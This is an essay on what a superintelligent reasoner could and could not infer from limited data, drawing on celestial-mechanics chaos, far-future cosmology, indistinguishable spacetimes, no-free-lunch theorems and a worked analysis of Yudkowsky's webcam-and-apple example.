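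A superintelligence would have to do the same, though it could still learn a good deal this way. The orbit's orientation in space is among the first things to become unknowable. Its eccentricity, or departure from a circle, varies much less. *Marginal Stability and Chaos in the Solar System* (Laskar, 1996) reports long simulations in which chaos changed the greatest eccentricity of the Earth's orbit by only about 0.02, and the large outer planets hardly changed their behaviour. A later project simulated 2,501 futures of the solar system over 5 billion years, all compatible with current measurements. Mercury's orbit became dangerously elongated in about 1 per cent of them, and in many of those cases Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. A reasoner can therefore give the odds of a collision but cannot find out which of the 2,501 futures is ours.

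Other evidence can extend the reconstruction of the past. The shape of the Earth's orbit affects the climate, and the climate leaves traces in mud on the sea floor. *Reduced variations in Earth's and Mars' orbital inclination and Earth's obliquity* (2022) describes how Zeebe and Lourens compared calculated orbital histories with deep-sea sediments and chose the one that fitted best. That history agrees with the sediments back to about 58 million years ago, beyond the point where calculation alone stops giving a unique answer. Older rocks might allow a superintelligence to go further, but it would need the evidence from those rocks, because no amount of reasoning about the planets' present positions would give the same result.

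### When the other galaxies are gone

In the far future, observers may lose the evidence for the most basic facts about the universe. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) describes what astronomers in our galaxy would see then. Dark energy, a form of energy that seems to fill empty space evenly, is accelerating the expansion of the universe. Gravity holds the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their small neighbours together, and these will merge into one galaxy. In about 100 billion years, everything else will be too far away for any new light from it to ever reach us. The old light will become fainter and redder until, by the time the longest-lived stars are dying, no other galaxy is visible.

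Astronomers discovered the universe's expansion by observing that distant galaxies are moving away from us, so this evidence will disappear when those galaxies pass out of view. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, will also fade. After 100 billion years, its typical wavelength will be about a metre and its intensity will have dropped by a factor of about a trillion. Before the universe is 50 times its present age, the wavelength will exceed 300 kilometres, and the thin gas between the stars will then keep the radiation out of the galaxy.

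The chemical elements provide a third kind of evidence. The early universe turned about a quarter of its ordinary matter into helium and left a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Stars make more helium and destroy deuterium. Krauss and Scherrer cite an estimate that helium will eventually make up 60 per cent, so most of it will have come from stars. Astronomers can now find nearly untouched deuterium in distant gas clouds, but those clouds will be out of sight too.

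These future observers could still know general relativity, which they could test on planets and clocks. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître used the theory to argue for an expanding universe with a beginning, but according to Krauss and Scherrer, his argument also needs the assumption that matter is spread evenly through space. The observers would see one galaxy surrounded by nothing. General relativity allows a single galaxy in an empty, static space, at least for a while, so they would have the wrong picture of the universe despite knowing the right law.

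Astronomers in the far future could work out that their galaxy had not existed forever, since its oldest stars give a minimum age and the total amount of helium gives a maximum. Krauss and Scherrer think these astronomers would otherwise be "fundamentally incapable of determining the true nature of the universe". They would probably believe in a single island of stars in endless empty space, as many astronomers did around 1900.

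### Stars that leave the galaxy

The astronomer Abraham Loeb agrees that the galaxies and the background radiation will vanish, but he thinks the observers could still discover the expansion. In *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars* (2011), he points out that the black hole at the centre of our galaxy occasionally throws out a star fast enough to escape. This happens once every 100,000 years, give or take a factor of ten, and should continue long after the other galaxies have gone.

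Two effects change the speed of an escaping star. The galaxy's gravity pulls it back, and the expansion that dark energy drives carries it outwards. At distance r, its acceleration is

−GM/r² + H²r

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the galaxy within that distance and H is the rate at which dark energy makes space expand. The first term shrinks with distance and the second grows. For a galaxy of 10 trillion solar masses, they balance at about 7.5 million light-years. A star travelling at 1,000 kilometres per second gets there in some 2 billion years, and from then on it speeds up.

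An observer could estimate an escaping star's distance from its brightness and track its speed from the changing colours of its light. Much further out, the star's speed would become proportional to its distance, the same pattern that first revealed the expansion of the universe. Escaping stars are therefore a direct counterexample to Krauss and Scherrer's claim that observers would have nothing to observe on the scales where dark energy dominates.

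Loeb then reconstructs some of the history. A galaxy of this kind should have formed with about 100 to 200 times the average density of its surroundings, so its present density indicates how dense the universe was at the time, and therefore roughly how old it was. The ages of the galaxy's stars give the time since. Loeb also suggests looking for the original mix of light elements in stars that contain little material from earlier stars. He offers this only as a possible clue and doesn't calculate how well it would work after a trillion years. Krauss and Scherrer are much more pessimistic about this method.

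The measurements would be extremely hard. Sun-like stars burn out long before they reach the greatest distances, so observers would have to rely on smaller, fainter ones. A decade of observation with the best spectrographs planned when Loeb wrote would have been about 30 times too insensitive to detect the acceleration of today's hypervelocity stars, even ignoring their faintness. Loeb remarks that experimenters have a trillion years to improve their instruments. His method also assumes that dark energy stays constant, although observing the same stars would test that assumption.

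Krauss and Scherrer showed that each trace cosmologists rely on today would fade, but if Loeb is right, a subtler one would remain, and they were too quick to conclude that all the evidence would be lost. A superintelligence may well be better than people at thinking of such traces, which is a reason to doubt claims that a fact can't be inferred when only the obvious traces have been checked. It would still need telescopes that could detect the stars outside the galaxy. Without them, it could use Loeb's argument only to work out what kind of telescope to build.

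The escaping stars could reveal the expansion of the universe and help show that it was once much denser, and an observer might reasonably conclude that other galaxies had formed. But the stars would carry practically no information about any particular galaxy.

Something similar is already happening to the most distant galaxies we can see. In an earlier paper, *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, Loeb calculated that if dark energy stays constant, we will see some very distant sources only up to an age of about 4 to 6 billion years. The light they emit after that will never reach us, and their images will slowly freeze and fade. Astronomers can compare them with older galaxies nearby and infer what galaxies of that sort usually become. But if one of the distant galaxies collided with a neighbour after emitting the last light that can reach us, no observer here will ever find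 out.

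## Different worlds that would produce the same data

A galactic collision whose light never reaches us leaves us no data. More often, a reasoner has plenty of data, but two incompatible explanations fit it equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Relatedly, statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value.

### The same pull from different bodies

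Isaac Newton proved that a perfectly round body attracts everything outside it as if all its mass were at its centre, a result called the shell theorem. An object falling at a distance r from the centre of a body of mass M accelerates at GM/r², no matter how the mass is layered inside the body.

A solid ball the size of the Earth, a thin hollow shell of the same size, and a black hole less than two centimetres across could all have the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. An apple 6,371 kilometres from the centre of any of them would accelerate towards it at 9.8 metres per second squared, and at twice that distance it would accelerate at 2.5. An observer who timed falling apples only at these distances or farther out could not tell which body was pulling them, however long the observations continued. An observer who knew the gravitational constant could work out the body's total mass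 from these data, but not how that mass was arranged.

Measurements below the surface would distinguish these worlds. Halfway to the centre, the apple would accelerate at 4.9 metres per second squared in the ball of uniform density, accelerate at 39 around the black hole, and float inside the shell. Even a mine is deep enough to help. In 1854 the astronomer George Airy swung pendulums at the top and bottom of a coal mine and found that gravity was slightly stronger at the bottom, whereas in a ball of uniform density it would have been weaker.

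Another kind of data works from outside. A hollow shell resists changes to its spin more than a solid ball of the same mass and size. On the usual scale, the shell scores 0.67 and a uniform ball 0.4. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis gives a value of about 0.33, so the Earth must be denser towards the middle. (The wobble occurs because the Earth bulges at the equator, so it isn't quite the perfect sphere that the theorem requires.)

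### A light planet nearby or a heavy one far away

Suppose an unseen planet orbits far outside the others. It pulls the Sun and the known planets in nearly the same direction with nearly the same strength, and observers who move along with them can't detect the shared part of the motion. They can detect only the tidal effect, which is the difference between the pull on one body and the pull on another. If the unseen planet has mass M and distance d, its tidal effect on a body at distance x from the Sun, along the line towards the planet, is roughly

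2GMx/d³

Doubling an unseen planet's distance divides its main effect on Saturn's motion relative to the Sun by eight, and multiplying its mass by eight restores it. A planet of 5 Earth masses at 300 times the Earth's distance from the Sun therefore has the same main effect as one of 40 Earth masses at 600 times that distance. When Saturn lies in the planet's direction from the Sun, either planet would accelerate Saturn relative to the Sun by about 6.6 × 10^−14 metres per second squared. If constant for a year, that acceleration would shift Saturn by 33 metres.

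The formula leaves out smaller terms that can distinguish the two planets. The largest makes the tidal effect slightly stronger on the side of the Sun facing the planet and slightly weaker on the opposite side. For Saturn, this correction is about 5 per cent for the nearer planet and 2.5 per cent for the farther one. Over the year, the two planets would produce shifts that differ by about 80 centimetres. Astronomers looking for Planet Nine, a hypothetical planet far beyond Neptune, face the same trade-off. A telescope image would make it much easier to tell the two planets apart, because as the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer planet would appear to shift twice as far against the stars as the farther one.

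If old records of Saturn's position contain a faint trace of those 80 centimetres, a superintelligence might detect it through better analysis, within the limits set by noise. But it could not distinguish the ball from the shell by analysing the pull outside them, because that pull is exactly the same for both.

### Universes that look the same from inside

Even with a perfect record of everything visible, an observer could not tell some possible worlds apart. The best-known examples come from general relativity, which models the universe as a spacetime, meaning all the events that ever happen anywhere and the geometry that relates them. Since nothing travels faster than light, an observer can have received signals only from part of a spacetime, called the observer's past light cone.

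*Indistinguishable Space-Times and the Fundamental Group* (Glymour, 1977) works out what it would mean for two spacetimes to be indistinguishable to everyone inside them, including observers who live forever. *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes* (Norton, 2009) illustrates the basic idea with an ant on an infinite sheet of paper. The ant can survey only the 10,000 square feet around it, so it would see the same flat patch if the sheet were rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

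An ant could walk around the cylinder and find out, but an observer in an expanding universe may not be able to. David Malament's *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times* (1977) describes a universe with one dimension of space that expands so rapidly that light can cross only a limited part of it, even in infinite time. Measured in units that stretch with space, a ray of light travels at most π units in either direction, so an immortal observer who stays in one place never sees more than 2π units. Nobody in such a universe could ever find out whether space is an infinite line or a circle 2π units around.

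Malament also considered a weaker condition, under which universe A is indistinguishable from universe B if everything an observer at any point in A could have seen has an exact copy somewhere in B. The inhabitants of A then can't rule out that they live in B, though the inhabitants of B may be able to rule out that they live in A. Malament conjectured that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart, and Manchak proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2009).

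*The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) gives a simplified version of the proof. It starts with a universe A and an infinite list of events p1, p2, p3 and so on, chosen so that anything visible from anywhere in A is visible from at least one event on the list. The proof then uses infinitely many copies of A. The first copy has a slit in a region that is invisible from p1. The second copy has the same slit, and the top edge of each slit is glued to the bottom edge of the other. Anything that enters a slit in one copy comes out in the other, so the slits form a wormhole. The third copy is joined to its neighbours by slits that are invisible from p2, the fifth by slits that are invisible from p3, and so on forever.

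The resulting chain of universes counts as a single spacetime, B. The first copy contains everything visible from p1, the third contains everything visible from p2, and the even-numbered copies are buffers. Every observer in A therefore has a double in B who has seen exactly the same things. But B is a different universe, because it has infinitely many wormholes.

The theorem holds unless A contains an event from which the whole of spacetime is visible, which would leave nowhere to hide a slit. Manchak calls spacetimes with such an event "causally bizarre", and they all allow a form of time travel. B also satisfies every local condition that A satisfies, including Einstein's equations, because each small region of B is a copy of a small region of A. So even a reasoner that assumes the laws it finds nearby hold everywhere can't tell A from B.

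No real observer knows the exact geometry of an entire past light cone, but *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) points out that this idealization makes the theorem stronger, because if perfect knowledge of the visible region is not enough, imperfect knowledge won't be either. *On Under-determination in Cosmology* (Butterfield, 2014) describes a later result of Manchak's about large-scale properties such as isotropy, which means that no direction in space is special at any point. Even if A is isotropic, it has an indistinguishable counterpart that isn't. Malament found that if a universe allows time travel, meaning that it contains a path that loops back into its own past, some observer can find out about it, but no observer can ever be sure that there is no such path.

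These results concern particular facts about the universe as a whole. Norton and Butterfield both stress that they don't cast doubt on general relativity, since A and B both obey it. The results also give no reason to doubt that Neptune exists, since it is well inside our past light cone. But a superintelligence that knew every law and had seen everything it could see might still not know whether space is infinite.

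### Can induction settle it?

Nobody seriously believes in the chain universe, and Norton initially thought that ordinary induction would rule it out. We have never seen a wormhole to a duplicate universe, so we shouldn't expect to see one. He then looked for a justification for this inference but couldn't find one.

One candidate is the rule that what has always happened will continue to happen. Norton considers an empty universe that stops at a certain moment. Any observer who waited another millisecond and recorded the result would have found that another millisecond came. Under the rule, such observers should conclude that time never ends. But observers in a universe that will collapse in a "big crunch" would have the same record, and for them the conclusion would be false. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and Norton doubts that anyone can state them without saying, in effect, that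 the rule applies except where it doesn't.

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, seems to count against a universe that contains 27 copies of everything we see. Norton replies that the razor is a fallible rule of thumb and that no clear rules define what counts as simple. Physicists who reject universes with missing pieces often appeal to a different principle, that there is no reason for a universe to stop where it could continue. That principle would favour keeping the 27 copies.

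Norton contrasts this with radioactive decay. Quantum theory gives an atom a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one half-life, and so a 99.9 per cent chance of decaying within ten. General relativity allows both A and B but assigns no probability to either. A Bayesian could assign priors, but Norton thinks these would just express the same doubtful principles in numbers. He considers belief in wormholes just as unjustified and calls the problem intractable.

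In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025), one commenter argued that Manchak's theorem is ordinary scepticism in mathematical form. No observation can refute the idea that the universe began three seconds ago, complete with our memories, yet we still know that we were born. The commenter's point was that scientific knowledge has never required data that logically exclude every alternative. Manchak replied that his theorem allows the reasoner more than logic. Even if the reasoner assumes that all local laws hold throughout the universe, the data still fit more than one universe unless the reasoner also assumes something about the universe's overall structure.

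Another commenter suggested a more ambitious kind of induction, from the whole visible region to every region of the same kind. Manchak liked the idea but doubted it would be enough. The line and the circle in Malament's example are both isotropic, and every observer's entire view is the same in both.

Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, object that Manchak's universes are not physically reasonable and propose a further condition to exclude them. Butterfield is less willing to dismiss them, since an artificial construction can still have features that are common among a theory's models. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, tries to make the construction more realistic. He starts with a standard expanding universe that begins in a Big Bang and contains matter without pressure, then replaces one of the buffers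 with a region based on a well-known model of a collapsing star, run backwards in time. The joined universe obeys Einstein's equations and the usual conditions on energy, but some paths through it extend forever into the past. Linford concludes that we can't know whether everything began with the Big Bang.

Under some assumptions, the data would fit only one universe. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (Lesourd, 2021) proves that two indistinguishable universes must be the same if one has finite space and no light rays of a certain kind, and the other has no time loops or holes (along with some technical conditions). Someone in the finite universe can then eventually see all of space as it was at one time, and the equations determine the rest. But the reasoner still has to assume that its universe has no holes, and if the universe's expansion is accelerating, there may be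 regions that nobody can ever see.

Cosmologists usually rely on the cosmological principle, which holds that on large enough scales the universe is much the same everywhere and in every direction. If the principle is true, it removes most of the ambiguity, because the universe's geometry then depends only on the curvature of space and on how the universe's size changes with time. Butterfield finds good evidence for the principle within the visible universe, which contains thousands of regions 300 million light-years across that look alike on average. He thinks there is much less reason to believe it holds for the entire universe.

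The commenter who spoke of ordinary scepticism is probably right about how scientists use the word "know". That doesn't answer Norton, who agrees that the inference is compelling but asks what supports it. A superintelligence would be no worse placed than we are to say what supports it, but it is hard to see how greater intelligence would help.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) presents a more general version of the problem. Its no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible worlds.

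Suppose a world consists of the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A reasoner sees seven answers and has to guess the other three. Eight of the 1,024 possible worlds match what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the remaining answers. If these eight are equally probable, any guess about any remaining question has a 50 per cent chance of being right. A brilliant reasoner will therefore get 1.5 of the three right on average, the same as a reasoner that bets against every pattern it finds.

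This objection to the webcam claim assumes that all worlds are equally probable, which means being certain in advance that the seen answers carry no information about the unseen ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems are nothing like random draws from all possible problems. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to produce the rest. Film, by contrast, compresses easily. If three webcam frames shrink from 22 million bits to 2.2 million, the chance of a random string compressing that much is less than 1 in 2^19,000,000.

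Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks share this bias towards simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and language models were more likely to produce simple sequences even before training. One general-purpose learner may therefore do well on many real problems, although no learner does well on all conceivable ones.

This seems a good answer to anyone who uses the theorems to argue that a superintelligence couldn't learn from a few frames. But it doesn't show which simple pattern continues beyond the data. The solid ball and the hollow shell are both easy to describe, and the film of the apple is equally compressible above either. The evidence that the world is orderly also comes from the part people have observed, so extending it to the rest is another induction.

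### Theories nobody has thought of

So far, the reasoner has known what the alternatives are. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford worries about alternatives that scientists have failed to think of. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the best remaining option among those they have considered, which works only if the true theory was among them. Stanford argues from the historical record that it often wasn't.

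Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both. That idea would have fitted the evidence of the time just as well, and later biologists adopted a version of it. Stanford infers that today's scientists probably overlook serious alternatives too.

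Linford finds the same gap in an argument about the Big Bang. In 2012 the physicists Audrey Mithani and Alexander Vilenkin examined three scenarios for a universe without a beginning, found that none could extend forever into the past, and concluded that the universe probably had a beginning. Linford objects that they had ruled out only scenarios that people had thought of. Suppose that a favoured theory starts with a probability of 30 per cent, its known rivals have 60 per cent and all the unknown ones share 10 per cent. If the data eliminate the known rivals and fit the remaining theories equally well, the favoured theory rises to 75 per cent and the unknown ones to 25 per cent. A reasoner that ignored the unknown theories would instead give the favoured theory 100 per cent.

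An ideal Solomonoff reasoner would escape this problem, at least among computable theories, because it considers all of them. A real machine would have to search selectively, and if it learned to search from human science, it might share some of our blind spots. Still, it could surely consider far more theories than Darwin did, and sometimes that is enough. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, he relied largely on rocks and fossils that other people had already described. A machine that thought of continental drift earlier could have found much of the evidence for it in published work.

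In Stanford's examples, though, the neglected theory fitted the existing evidence only as well as the accepted one. If Darwin had thought of the one he missed, he would have had two theories instead of one, and a good reason to be less confident. He might also have thought of a breeding experiment to decide between them. A superintelligence would likewise find more cases than we do where different theories fit the data equally well, and more ways to decide between them.

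### When simplicity is evidence

A defender of the webcam claim could say that the reasoner should break all these ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Sometimes the data support that choice. Suppose one hypothesis requires a planet's orbit to be a circle, while another allows a thousand shapes, including the circle, with equal probability. If the orbit turns out to be a circle, the data were a thousand times as probable under the simpler hypothesis, which is about ten bits of evidence in its favor.

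Background knowledge can also favour the simpler explanation. We can reject the hollow Earth without any general principle about simplicity, because we know that rock isn't strong enough to hold up a shell of that size. This fits Norton's view that good inductive inferences are justified by facts about the subject rather than by universal rules. If a survey of other stars showed that planets of 5 Earth masses at the nearer distance were ten times as common as planets of 40 Earth masses at the farther one, it would favour the nearer planet by about 3.3 bits. A reasoner that had seen only three frames of an apple would have neither the survey nor the facts about rock.

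We have neither kind of support for preferring the ordinary universe to the chain universe. Both predict everything we see equally well, and we have no sample of universes in which to count how often the simpler kind occurs. Solomonoff's weighting would penalize the chain universe for its longer description, but that penalty isn't based on any observation, and its size depends on which computer the description is written for. Preferring the ordinary universe is still sensible, since it is easier to work with and we can change our minds if we find a wormhole. But this preference isn't evidence that we live in the ordinary universe, because a reasoner in the chain universe would hold it just as confidently.

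A preference for simpler explanations can't settle how far away the unseen planet is, because a distance of 300 is no simpler than a distance of 600. To send a probe there, a machine would have to measure the missing 80 centimetres or find the planet with a telescope.

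## A worked case: a webcam and a falling apple

Yudkowsky's example is simple enough to work out in numbers. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second, and someone lets go of an apple just as it takes the first. After t seconds the apple has fallen ½gt², where g, the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface, is 9.81 metres per second squared (m/s²). The apple has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 millimetres by the third.

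### The acceleration from three frames

A reasoner can calculate the acceleration from the apple's positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three frames a time Δt apart, even if it doesn't know how fast the apple was moving at the start:

a = (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)/Δt²

Here the bracket is 0 − 10.9 + 21.8 = 10.9 millimetres. Dividing by the square of a thirtieth of a second, which is the same as multiplying by 900, gives back 9.81 m/s².

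Real measurements would be less exact. Suppose each pixel covers one millimetre of the scene, and the reasoner locates the apple to the nearest pixel. Its error could then be anything up to half a millimetre either way, and the typical error is 1/√12, or 0.29 millimetres. Because the formula counts the middle position twice, the typical error of the bracket is √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.29 = 0.71 millimetres. Multiplying by 900 gives an error of about 0.64 m/s² in the acceleration, or 6.5 per cent. (If the reasoner somehow knew that the apple had started from rest, it could get the error down to about 0.18.)

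The reasoner can express the answer in metres and seconds only if it knows the scale of the picture and the frame rate. The film alone gives an acceleration of 10.9 pixels per frame squared. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, an apple filmed at 12 frames a second would fall nearly the same number of pixels between frames.

Three frames also cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions perfectly. Checking that would take at least a fourth frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, suggests that Yudkowsky chose three frames because he thought they would be enough to notice acceleration. In a 2023 essay on the webcam sentence, titotal agrees that a reasoner would learn a great deal from the first few frames, but thinks the returns diminish fast and asks what frame 21 could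 add to the first 20.

### Effects from outside the picture

To find out what is pulling the apple, the reasoner would have to measure much smaller effects. If the pull comes from a round planet of radius R, gravity weakens by about 2gh/R over a height h. The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so over one metre the difference is 2 × 9.81/6,371,000, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s².

A camera that moves with the Earth can detect only the tidal part of the Moon's gravity. When the Moon is overhead, this is 2GMx/d³, where x is now the Earth's radius. The Moon has a mass of 7.35 × 10²² kilograms and is 384,400 kilometres away, so its tidal effect is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s². Neptune has a mass of 1.02 × 10²⁶ kilograms but comes no closer than about 4.3 billion kilometres, so its tidal effect is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ m/s².

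General relativity makes gravity at the surface of a planet slightly stronger than Newton's law does for the same mass. The fractional increase is GM/(Rc²), where c is the speed of light. For the Earth this is about 7 parts in 10 billion, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ m/s².

| Effect on the apple | Size in m/s² | Three-frame error divided by the effect | Filming time with ideal averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening of gravity over one metre | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 210,000 | about 140 years |
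| The Moon's tidal pull | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 580,000 | about 1,000 years |
| Relativistic correction | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 93 million | about 30 million years |
| Neptune's tidal pull | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 10²¹ years |

The filming times follow from the rule that averaging n measurements divides the error by √n. To bring the error down to the size of the Moon's effect, the reasoner needs 580,000² sets of three frames, or about 3.4 × 10¹¹. The camera produces ten sets a second, so this takes 3.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over a thousand years, of filming an apple in free fall.

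A clever reasoner could do much better with the same camera. The apple covers thousands of pixels, so fitting its whole outline should locate it far more precisely than rounding to the nearest pixel. If that made the position error 100 times smaller, the reasoner would need 10,000 times fewer sets, which would take about 40 days instead of a thousand years.

Using the frames in threes also wastes data. An apple takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, long enough for 14 frames. Even with the original position error, fitting one curve to all 14 gives the acceleration to within 0.0096 m/s², which is 66 times better than three frames. Detecting the Moon's effect then takes 77 million drops, or just over a year. With the smaller position error as well, it takes about 7,700 drops, or an hour.

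In practice an hour would be too short, because the Moon's pull can be detected only as a change over the day. The Moon slows the apple's fall slightly when it is overhead and speeds it up by half that amount when it is on the horizon, about six hours later or earlier. The filming times above are also only long enough to make the error equal to the effect. To measure an effect five times the error, the reasoner needs 25 times as much film, or about a day instead of an hour. Still, better analysis has reduced the filming time several million-fold, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people extract far less from data than they could.

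### Errors that averaging leaves in place

All these filming times assume random errors, but air resistance causes a systematic one. A 100-gram apple about six centimetres across is moving at 4.4 metres per second after falling a metre, and air resistance then reduces its acceleration by roughly 0.16 m/s², about 150,000 times the Moon's effect. The reasoner could try to subtract this, but its theory of air resistance would have to be accurate to better than one part in 100,000.

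The air also supports part of the apple's weight. If the room warms by three degrees, the air becomes about 1 per cent less dense and the apple's acceleration increases by 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ m/s², about 130 times the Moon's effect. Many rooms warm and cool once a day, so the reasoner could easily mistake the effect of this heating for the pull of a distant body. The measured acceleration also changes, by 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s², if the camera's clock starts to gain one second a day.

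Geophysicists do detect the Moon's pull with falling objects, but they drop a mirror in a vacuum chamber and track it with a laser and an atomic clock, so most of these errors never enter the data.

Neptune would be undetectable in practice even without such errors. With 14 frames per drop and the smaller position error, ideal averaging would still take about 10¹⁴ years, thousands of times the age of the universe.

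Even a perfect measurement of the apple's acceleration would not, alone, reveal the relativistic correction. The reasoner could explain the extra 7 parts in 10 billion with Newton's law and a slightly heavier Earth, since it has no other way to weigh the Earth. If it already knew the Earth's radius, it could look at how quickly gravity weakens with height, but Newton's law and general relativity disagree about that by only around 10⁻¹⁵ m/s² over a metre, which is as faint as Neptune's pull.

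### Two apples, a rocket and a computer animation

titotal reads the webcam sentence as saying that Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the reasoner's list after three frames, and that general relativity would be fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The essay argues against both, partly with an example of two apples falling side by side. They accelerate downwards together and don't visibly approach each other. According to titotal, someone who knew nothing of the Earth would take this as evidence against the idea that masses attract.

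The gravitational attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. An apple of mass m accelerates another at a distance r by Gm/r². For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, this is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1/0.25 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The essay gives 2 × 10⁻¹², less than a tenth of the correct value, apparently because titotal calculated the force correctly but did not divide it by the apple's mass. Left alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the essay.

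The correction doesn't affect the conclusion. Over three frames, each apple would move 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging many films might not help, because two apples close together could alter the airflow in a way that draws them together.

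But the two apples are weaker evidence against Newton than titotal suggests. The reasoner doesn't know the gravitational constant G, and seeing no attraction between the apples rules out only large values. With an error of 0.64 m/s², the film rules out values more than about 20 billion times the real one. This would make the reasoner less confident in Newton's law if it had expected a strong attraction, but would hardly change its mind if it had considered every possible strength.

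The essay's other examples are harder to answer. The camera might be in a spaceship that is steadily speeding up, so that the floor rises to meet the apple. The ground might pull everything with the same constant force at any height, or some unseen property like electric charge might determine how strongly things fall. Three frames fit all of these as well as they fit a planet. A planet's gravity weakens by three millionths of a metre per second squared over a metre of height, whereas the apparent gravity in the spaceship barely changes. To tell the two apart, the reasoner would need to detect a difference 210,000 times smaller than its error. (Einstein started from the same ambiguity when he developed general relativity.)

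A bent blade of grass is ambiguous too, though Yudkowsky thought a single frame of one might be enough. Its shape depends on its weight compared with its stiffness, so a blade twice as stiff would bend the same way if gravity were twice as strong. titotal points out that the reasoner doesn't know the density of the grass or what holds it upright, since a webcam can't show the inside of the cells.

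Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. Their makers never programmed in Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. If the reasoner had inferred either law from the pictures, it would have been wrong about the scene they show.

According to titotal, scientists found the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance hung from a wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A webcam would not record such an experiment by chance. In titotal's view, a superintelligence could do this work much faster than people did but would still have to do the experiments.

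### What the light contains

Several defenders of the claim replied that titotal should have looked at the light on the apple rather than its fall. A few numbers are enough to describe the fall, but the light is recorded in thousands of pixels. The apple's surface has highlights, soft shadows and perhaps drops of water that bend the light passing through them.

The Sun appears about half a degree wide from the Earth, so shadows have blurred edges. One metre behind the object that casts the shadow, the blurred strip, called the penumbra, is 9.3 millimetres wide. If each pixel covers one millimetre, the strip spans about nine pixels, and the reasoner could estimate the Sun's apparent size fairly accurately from a single sunlit frame. A lamp 9.3 millimetres across and a metre away would appear just as wide, but the reasoner could rule it out by comparing the shadows of two posts, which spread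 apart if the light is near and are parallel if it is far away. With posts a metre apart and shadows a metre long, the spreading would be detectable for a light up to roughly a kilometre away. If the reasoner saw no spreading, it could conclude that the light source is at least that far away and at least nine metres across.

This inference about something off screen is impressive, and it bears on titotal's objection that Newton's explanation requires an absurdly large unseen mass. A reasoner that has already found one huge body outside the picture has less reason to think a second one absurd. One commenter went further, arguing that a large, bright, distant object suggests that matter attracts matter, presumably because something has to hold the object together. But the shadows don't give the Sun's actual distance, so the source could be anything from nine metres to millions of kilometres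 wide.

A commenter on *That Alien Message* suggested other clues. A blue sky could indicate the size of air molecules, because small particles scatter blue light more than red, and the shape of a water drop could indicate how strongly its molecules hold together. If the light source glows because it is hot, its spectrum could suggest that light comes in packets, as it did to physicists around 1900. But titotal replies that a webcam's three colour measurements aren't enough to reconstruct a spectrum, especially for a reasoner that doesn't know what the colour filters let through. The commenter's reasoning also needs a correct guess about physics at nearly every step, and the same pixels may fit many other guesses.

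In principle, the reasoner could get to gravity indirectly by working out the laws of electromagnetism from the way light behaves, noticing that they imply a fixed speed of light, arriving at special relativity, and then asking how gravity fits in. Gravity's direct effect on the light is far too small to detect. Light crosses a three-metre room in ten billionths of a second, and in that time it falls 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, about a third of the width of a proton.

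### Reading the file

Before it can examine the shadows, the reasoner has to discover that its data are a picture. titotal assumes that it can. In another online discussion, one participant thought that a patient programmer could do this for an uncompressed image by noticing that the numbers nearly repeat every three values and again after each row. The programmer could then try simple programs that draw three-dimensional scenes until a red ball above a green plane produced roughly the right numbers. Such a program can be as short as 35 lines and needs only geometry, not the physics of atoms or gravity.

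A critic objected that hardly any video is stored as raw frames. Most formats compress each frame and record only how it differs from the others, so the reasoner would first have to decode the file. The optimist had already granted that decoding a modern video format might be harder than everything else combined. The claim is therefore easiest to defend for raw frames, and even then the reasoner has to come up with the idea of a camera.

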